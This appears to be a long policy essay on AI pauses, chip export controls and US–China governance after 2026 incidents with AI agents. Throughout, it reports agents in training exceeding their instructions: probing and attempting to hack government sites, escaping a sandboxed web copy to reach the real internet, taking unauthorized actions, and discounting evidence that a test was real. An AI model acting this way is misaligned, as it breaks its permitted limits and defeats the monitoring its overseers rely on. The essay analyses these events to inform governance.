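### Calls for a slowdown before July

The debate about slowing down began before the break-ins. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that people had missed for nearly twenty years. On 4 June, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code and that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. That month Anthropic's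 chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Yet Anthropic was not willing to stop alone. It had already dropped a promise to halt training of any model that crossed certain danger thresholds. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Polborn's model of a race predicts that careful developers will give way like this.

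The break-ins probably changed OpenAI's position more than Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of faster progress. He said the July incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Afterwards he said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. This resembles Cohen's account, in which nuclear leaders became cautious only after being frightened themselves.

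### The letter and the first pauses

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, including Amodei's, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 five days later. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

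The letter asked for rather little. Its signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this modest request was a large part of the letter's success. Its drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from calling for one now, and wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown. The signatories also acknowledged that no company could slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure", so signing did not commit anyone to doing so.

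OpenAI had probably stopped some training before the letter came out. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the company's first pause to July. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

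The new working rules may matter more than the two weeks. An automated monitor now has to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model in training. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must stop the run. OpenAI expected the new controls to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing cost of parts of its training, and that added cost will continue after attention to Hugging Face fades.

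The accident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also points to early test results for Astra, a then-unreleased model that took no part in the break-ins. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its internal safety policy, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So it might have paused some work on Astra without any crisis, although Anthropic's dropped promise shows how easily a company can abandon such a rule when keeping it becomes expensive.

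Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own cyber tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed under closer monitoring by the time of the disclosure. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

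Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they could not return until their teams had met certain targets. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that these moves began in April, so the July break-ins cannot have prompted the first of them.

Some of what Anthropic learned was not new to it either. It blamed poor operational security and two faults it had described in earlier reports on its models: a tendency to explain away evidence that a test was real, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. American reactor operators had been in a similar position before Three Mile Island.

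### Amodei's essay and a second OpenAI incident

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second was the accident at OpenAI. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the accident had happened to them, which is a demand for vicarious learning.

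Amodei knew the accident would be easy to dismiss because it had done so little damage. He said that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is speculative, but Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's experiments suggest that it is more useful to think about a near-miss this way.

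His plan had three parts. Frontier developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, whatever its rivals did. By then, Altman was also calling for a slowdown. Musk and Google's leaders had expressed support in public, which led a group of chatbot subscribers to sue all four companies on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to hold back.

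Two days later OpenAI had another accident. An agent in training that was meant to access only a stored copy of the web reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed both that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The company stopped the run. By 26 September it had also halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools.

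The same week, OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

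This second pause lasted eleven days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training under tighter controls and barred internet access during frontier model training.

### Two statements on 30 November

Both companies made further announcements on the last day of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would hold every American frontier developer to stricter standards. He also said that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Unlike the summer pauses, when both companies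 stopped work after something had gone wrong, this delay was not caused by an incident.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman signed the other statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how much smarter than people AI becomes. They also proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wanted other AI companies to agree to this too. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on the safeguards requirement, which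 could hold a company back if somebody independent set the levels and judged the safeguards.

### The developers that did not pause

Admitting that AI is dangerous is much easier for a company than changing how it works, and a company can improve its monitoring without slowing down. The table therefore separates these responses from accepting a limit, which here means stopping or delaying work the company would otherwise have done. "None known" means the developer is not known to have announced anything comparable by early December.

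| Developer | Acknowledged the danger | Changed its practice | Accepted a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Closer monitoring, no internet access in frontier training | Pauses of two weeks and eleven days, largest runs on hold for longer |
| Anthropic | Yes, already in June | Closer monitoring, outside evaluators inside the company | Partial pause of several weeks, later a delay of at least six weeks |
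| Google | Confirmed an incident, and staff signed the letter | None known | None known |
| Meta | Confirmed an incident, and staff signed the letter | None known | None known |
| xAI | Musk supported a slowdown in public | None known | None known |
| Chinese developers | Little sign of it | None known | None known |
| Mistral and Amazon | Little sign of it | None known | No, both published large models after July |

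Google and Meta are the most interesting cases because they had accidents of their own. Many of their employees signed the letter, but the only companies Nolan mentions as endorsing it are OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta employees seem to have been more alarmed than their leaders.

However, a company's silence is weak evidence that it changed nothing. Anthropic did not disclose its own pause until 31 August, so a table drawn up a week earlier would have left it out. Google and Meta may have tightened their tests without telling anyone. A change in practice may also have causes other than the crisis. Meta had begun to move from open to closed models before July, so that move does not count as a lesson from the break-ins, even though it reduces the number of people who can get its best models.

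Chinese developers had not reported any break-ins, and their reaction to the American calls for a slowdown was at best sceptical. Global Times, a newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, suspected a commercial motive. Chinese companies have some reason for suspicion. Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which several of them have allegedly used, and wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. He also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. France and China had refused to sign the test ban out of much the same suspicion. A Chinese developer could believe Anthropic's account of the July break-ins and still doubt that Chinese companies should be the ones to slow down.

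The American and Chinese governments did slightly better. In September Trump and Xi agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline was also the first thing the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on after the Cuban missile crisis. But Trump told reporters that same week in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

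Developers of open-weight models carried on much as before. Z.ai and Mistral had released new models by the end of October, and Amazon published Ergo the day after Anthropic and OpenAI made their statements. The industry had already been divided about open models in July. Another open letter, published before "Pacing the Frontier", had praised them as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, but Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it.

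These developers may have thought the lesson did not apply to them. The July accident involved more capable models than theirs and a test environment they had not built. But if open-weight models stay four to ten months behind the frontier, they will match OpenAI's July agents between late November 2026 and May 2027, or later if those agents ran on an unreleased model.

### Commercial motives and short pauses

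Critics in the United States also suspected that the companies were acting out of self-interest. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, the Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) suggested that a race to spend billions on ever larger models might not be the best sales pitch. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Nolan thought each was trying to look more careful than the other without losing customers. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest share offering on record, and announced its six-week delay eleven days later.

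Restraint can be useful even when its motive is commercial. American reactor operators policed one another largely out of self-interest, and it worked fairly well. The motive matters more for how long restraint lasts and how far it spreads. A company that slows down to reassure investors may speed up again if those investors start to worry about its market share instead. A small open-weight developer with no shares to sell and no reputation for caution has less to gain from slowing down.

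The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 of the roughly 130 days between its disclosure in July and the end of November, and neither stopped all its work. Gizmodo accused both companies of paying lip service to global safeguards while continuing their own development. By December each company had a new model among the best on the market, and OpenAI's was called Astra.

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on what it is compared with. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls it very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might set it back more than the delay. This is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. Eli Lifland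 (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares the delay with the work that remains. He thinks that making superhuman AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and that governments would therefore need an international agreement. If he is right, even a six-week delay every year would not give Anthropic nearly enough time.

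The second OpenAI incident is probably the best evidence for the sceptics. It came less than five weeks after the company announced its new safeguards, and an agent again reached the internet when it should not have been able to. The superpowers had similar trouble with their warning systems. But the September accident was much milder than the July one, and OpenAI responded within a week by stopping far more of its work. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again, which suggests it no longer thinks of a pause as a one-off.

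OpenAI may not retain what it learned. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, among them the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and a researcher who had led safety teams. Madsen suspected that staff turnover helped coal mines forget their accidents, and a company that loses its safety leaders in the same summer as an accident could forget much sooner.

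### The case for optimism

Still, OpenAI and Anthropic moved quickly. Within six weeks of the disclosure, both had stopped some of their most valuable work, though no law required them to. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis, and WANO three years after Chernobyl. Those were lasting institutions, which take longer to create than a pause that a chief executive can order in an afternoon and cancel two weeks later. But companies that can stop this quickly might also be able to stop in time if they saw a much worse accident coming.

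The accident also did not visibly make OpenAI and Anthropic race harder against each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* had warned that it could, if each thought the other more likely to cause a disaster. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to see the break-in as a failing peculiar to OpenAI, and pointed out that Anthropic had had similar incidents. Anthropic could instead have presented the break-in as a reason to buy Claude. American companies do still express fear of a more dangerous rival when they talk about China.

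Some people in the industry thought the letter had worked. The commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible "success story" for it and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. The letter is very unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first pause, which had probably already begun. But it may have made a pause easier for Anthropic to admit to, after the company had argued that it would not need one. Anthropic's delay in November was the kind of early action Roon hoped for.

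Amodei hopes good practice will spread by example, in what he calls a race to the top. He says when new recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that it works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which also pulls its rivals into a faster race for capability. The mechanism would also work best on companies that compete for the same few researchers and customers. Google and Meta fit that description much better than a developer in Hangzhou does, and someone who has downloaded a model fits it even less.

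Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race supports his view, because firms in the model stop safely only if each can quickly see that the other has stopped. In August, OpenAI received no official word of Anthropic's pause until most of it was over. Outside evaluators with access to each company could shorten that delay to days, which may make Anthropic's promise to admit them more important than any of the pauses. The evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

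### How far the break-ins explain the changes

Several other things happened in the same months, so nobody can say exactly how much the break-ins contributed. AI was advancing faster, Astra was approaching a level at which OpenAI had already promised to stop, politicians were asking questions, and two companies were getting ready to sell shares. OpenAI's first pause is the clearest sign that the crisis had an effect, because it came soon after the accident and Altman gave the accident as the reason. Amodei's case is more mixed. He named the accident at OpenAI as one of the two things that convinced him developers must slow down, but Anthropic had called for a coordinated way of pausing before the break-ins, and no incident caused his delay in November.

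Nye found that the superpowers learned most about preventing accidents and least about the arms race. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made many changes to how they contain and monitor their models, and fairly few to how fast they build them. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that companies take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because they have to, rather than wait for a fixed period. A two-week pause could be enough by that measure, but the accident in September showed that OpenAI had not met its own standard when it restarted.

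Four months is also a short time to judge the developers that did nothing, and Google or Meta could still announce a pause. Khrushchev stayed cautious for the rest of his time in office, but nobody yet knows whether Altman will do so after a rival's next release. The break-ins were minor, and a more harmful accident might persuade companies that ignored them to change course, or it might convince governments that they need the most powerful AI before anyone else gets it.

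## Can restraint be imposed on actors that have not learned?

The main reply to the objection that AI has too many developers is that not all of them have to learn from a crisis. If a few governments or suppliers learn, they may be able to restrain everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked this way, with seven governments deciding what all their exporters could sell.

Suppose two governments could impose controls on twenty AI developers, and each government and developer has an 80 per cent chance of learning restraint from a crisis, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty developers learn is about 1 per cent (0.8^20), while the chance that both governments learn is 64 per cent. Even if the governments' controls then worked only half the time, the overall chance of success would be 32 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but the gap is so large that a pessimist cannot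 rely on the number of developers alone, and has to show either that no small group could control them or that the group that could is unlikely to use its power well.

### The smallest group that could bind the rest

The United States could stop frontier training by itself today, since every frontier developer is American. But if the present lag holds, Chinese developers would take about four to ten months to reach the level at which the Americans stopped, so a lasting limit needs China too. France also matters for open models, because Mistral is based there.

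Controlling the chip supply does not require China's consent. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could in principle ration computing power for everyone else. This could slow Chinese developers considerably but not stop them, because China already has many chips and is learning to make better ones.

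Models that are already public are much harder to control. The largest need rented servers, so governments of the countries that host those servers have some influence over their use. Gomes cites a finding that 30 countries host public cloud services with the type of chip that AI needs. A model that runs on a gaming computer doesn't need rented servers, so governments can't influence its use this way.

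| Aim | Smallest group that could achieve it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause frontier training for some months | United States | Chinese developers catch up |
| Limit frontier training for years | United States and China | Each has to be able to check the other |
| Slow developers elsewhere without their consent | United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | Smuggling, rented computers, Chinese chips |
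| Prevent new open releases near the frontier | United States, China and France | More countries matter as training gets cheaper |
| Restrict the use of very large released models | About 30 governments | Privately owned servers |
| Restrict the use of small released models | Nobody | Copies on home computers |

The reply therefore depends on when governments learn. If they learn from a crisis caused by a model that people have already downloaded, they can apply the lesson only to later models.

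### Chips and rented computing power

Chip controls restrain a developer regardless of what it believes. The United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need American permission to supply a customer in China. The United States has built up these rules since October 2022, but not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials began judging sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them.

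Chinese companies found several ways round the rules. Quartz (2026) reports that some may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department responded in May 2026 with guidance that such sales had needed a licence since 2023. But the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they already had (Holland & Knight, 2026).

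Others relied on smugglers. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up one network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

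Senators asked Huang mostly about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Chris McGuire describes its history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In October 2023 the United States barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. It needed no licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed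 was diverting chips.

The objection that there are too many actors also applies to the supply chain. One company designs most of the chips, but many resellers, server makers and data centres handle them, and a single careless or dishonest firm can supply a Chinese developer. McGuire says the affair illustrates the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

In November 2026 the US government tried to close the largest remaining gap, which let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its new rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant"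 computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would take just over seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that size abroad without crossing the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, which makes it hard to split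 up a single large training run. It restricts experiments less, because a company could spread them over several unconnected sites, and experiments use most of a developer's computing power.

The rule may still have a real effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its rented Nvidia chips. McGuire expects Congress to tighten the controls further by passing three measures by the end of the year, including one that bars sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and one that restricts chipmaking machines.

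Washington designed the chip controls to keep China behind, and they don't limit how fast American companies go, so they are not crisis-driven restraint. They reduce the number of dangerous actors, which helps only if the main danger comes from the followers rather than the leader.

### Chips compared with uranium

Export licences can restrain chip suppliers much as they restrain nuclear suppliers, because in both cases an official who understands the danger can stop a salesman who does not. Advanced chips even come from fewer sources than reactors did in the 1970s. But governments have been slow to fix gaps in both sets of controls. Nuclear suppliers agreed to stricter inspections only after Iraq's secret programme was exposed. The United States took four years from its first chip controls to close the rental gap, and did so when the Megaspeed affair was in the news.

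Nuclear export controls and chip controls differ greatly in membership. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so both sides of the Cold War were restraining third countries together. China is the target of the chip controls, and its government can reasonably regard them as an attempt to win the AI race.

Stolen or smuggled technology is also more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts but never produced a bomb, whereas a smuggled chip works as soon as somebody installs it. Unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied, and the company that trained it can publish copies that don't depend on the chips used to train it.

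Controls on chips also weaken as training gets cheaper. A simple bomb takes about as much plutonium now as it did in 1945, but Kembery projects that the cost of training a model to a given level will fall roughly fourfold a year. A compute threshold that stops a dangerous training run in 2026 might have to be several times lower in 2027 to stop the same run, though a little less than four times lower, because some of the saving comes from cheaper chips rather than better methods. After a few years the threshold would cover thousands of ordinary companies. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls give governments time before competitors catch up, and that governments should decide how to use it. This is a fair summary of what chip controls can do, and is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

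### Government control of releases

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

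The Anthropic case shows how much power a government can have over a closed model. Such a model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so a government can cut off every customer by giving an order to one company, and it can do so before any disaster. The same order to Moonshot would not delete the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

It also shows that secrecy is a weakness. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If a government blocks a model without publishing its reasons, other developers cannot learn what was wrong with the model, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted out of caution or dislike of the company.

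Amodei proposed a more open version in June, modelled on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic might gain commercially from such a law, since a large company can pay for tests more easily than a small one. That is hardly a reason to drop the tests, but it is a reason to look carefully at who has to pay for them.

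In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, there was an 82 per cent chance that at least one of ten developers, judging independently, would release a harmful model. A single regulator with the same skill would allow it only 16 per cent of the time. But the regulator would also wrongly block 16 per cent of models that were as beneficial as that one was harmful, whereas ten independent developers would almost never all hold one back. Central control prevents disasters but loses some benefits, so it is worthwhile only where the harm would be very large or impossible to undo. A regulator that collected evidence from all ten developers could make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

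### Agreements between companies

Companies could also agree to limit themselves, but competition law treats a promise among rivals to hold back their products much like a promise to raise prices. Subscribers relied on this principle when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do.

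The experts have a point, because an exemption for "safety" could protect a cartel. A company may lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The waiver would mainly help companies that already want to slow down but are afraid to go first. At least among the three to five companies at the frontier, it could relieve the pressure that makes careful actors relax their precautions in Polborn's model. But it could not bind a developer that refused to sign, so it is a much weaker way than legislation to restrain actors that have not learned.

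### Open models and liability

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and otherwise give researchers and customers more limited access. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A legal requirement would end that if the United States, China and France all adopted it. The United States has moved the other way. Its November rule on chips also abolished the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which had covered only closed models.

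Gomes doubts that restricting open models deals with the real vulnerability. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by training it on as few as ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for under 20 cents. Keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but OpenAI can watch who uses that service and switch it off, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

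Gomes would build the controls into the chips. A chip could keep a tamper-proof record of the training it performs, or refuse to run a very large job that nobody has approved. This might eventually give the few companies that make chips power over released models. But the chips already in use have no such features and will work for years, and small models will run on almost any hardware.

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, so even a selfish company that learned nothing from a crisis would have a reason to be careful. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $50 million. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. But if the company is worth only $2 billion, the precaution would reduce its own expected damages by just $10 million, so a selfish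 company would not spend the money. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for small developers and for the biggest disasters. Compulsory insurance would help, especially if developers insured one another as American reactor operators do.

Liability also restrains few of the people who download models. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised product liability rules can hold a company liable for a modified model it deploys, but that liability does little about misuse outside business. The rules also exempt free open-source software supplied non-commercially. A hobbyist or a terrorist group has few assets that a court could seize.

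### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any lasting limit on frontier training would need both the United States and China, which began to talk in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue about AI in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). During the visit, Xi had urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

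Most of what followed exists only in speeches and interviews, or in one side's account.

| Point | Who announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | In writing on both sides |
| Dialogue on AI in November | Both governments, September | In writing on both sides |
| Sharing methods for testing models | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 10 November | Said in a speech |
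| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November | Said, with no details |
| AI "always under human control" | China, after the same meeting | In China's account only |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, 20 November | Said on television |
| Manchester Compact | British government, 30 November | A proposal |

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's description of the testing plan, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his claim about military decisions. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work.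 Even the plan for the incident channel was vague. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The written points commit the two governments to talk, but do not limit what a developer may build. They still have some value, since the 1963 hotline set no limits either. But the test ban that came after the hotline followed five years of negotiation, and these talks have barely begun.

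Coercion may also make agreement harder. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the things that could test the détente. If the United States needs China's consent to a lasting limit, it cannot judge chip controls only by how far they hold China back. The controls might bring China into negotiations by giving the United States something to trade away, or they might persuade China that the Americans only want to win.

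*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States, China, France and Japan, but Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union. The group also decides by consensus, so a compact is likely to go no further than the most reluctant member will accept, as happened with the nuclear suppliers.

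### A treaty for AI, or threats of sabotage

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager propose a stronger approach in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They compare ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses and find that only one multilateral option has a strong historical precedent. It combines stopping the technology from spreading with norms for how its owners may use it. They call this NPT+, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and think it may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, though perhaps not enough for every risk.

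NPT+ fits the reply to the objection from numbers very well, because only the states that already have the technology would need to lead. Those states are harder to identify for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and a test makes the difference obvious. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as AI Frontiers observes, so any line between permitted and forbidden systems would be somewhat arbitrary and would go out of date. The plan also depends on the leading states restraining themselves, and the nuclear powers have a poor record of keeping that half of their bargain.

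Another proposal does not require states to reach an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. If one state's project seemed close to giving it decisive power, its rivals would sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. For terrorists and other groups that threats cannot deter, they recommend tracking AI chips much as governments track fissile material.

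The threat of an attack on its AI projects would restrain a government even if it had learned only that its rivals were watching. This is plausible for very large projects, because their data centres are hard to hide. But the analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack and can wait to be sure that one has happened. A state that wants to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, on uncertain evidence about a rival's software, and will be tempted to act early. It could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, and its attack could backfire, as Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor may have done. The threat also would not deter a developer six months behind the frontier, or people who run a downloaded model at home, because neither is a target worth risking war over.

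### The dangers of concentrated control

Any small group powerful enough to restrain everyone else could also abuse that power. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, but he also warns that AI could give them unprecedented means of surveillance and weapons that obey unlawful orders. He doubts that either governments or companies can be fully trusted with AI. The nuclear precedent is not reassuring, because a government with a monopoly on AI could use it on its own citizens every day, while a monopoly on the bomb gives it little power over them because they know it will not bomb them.

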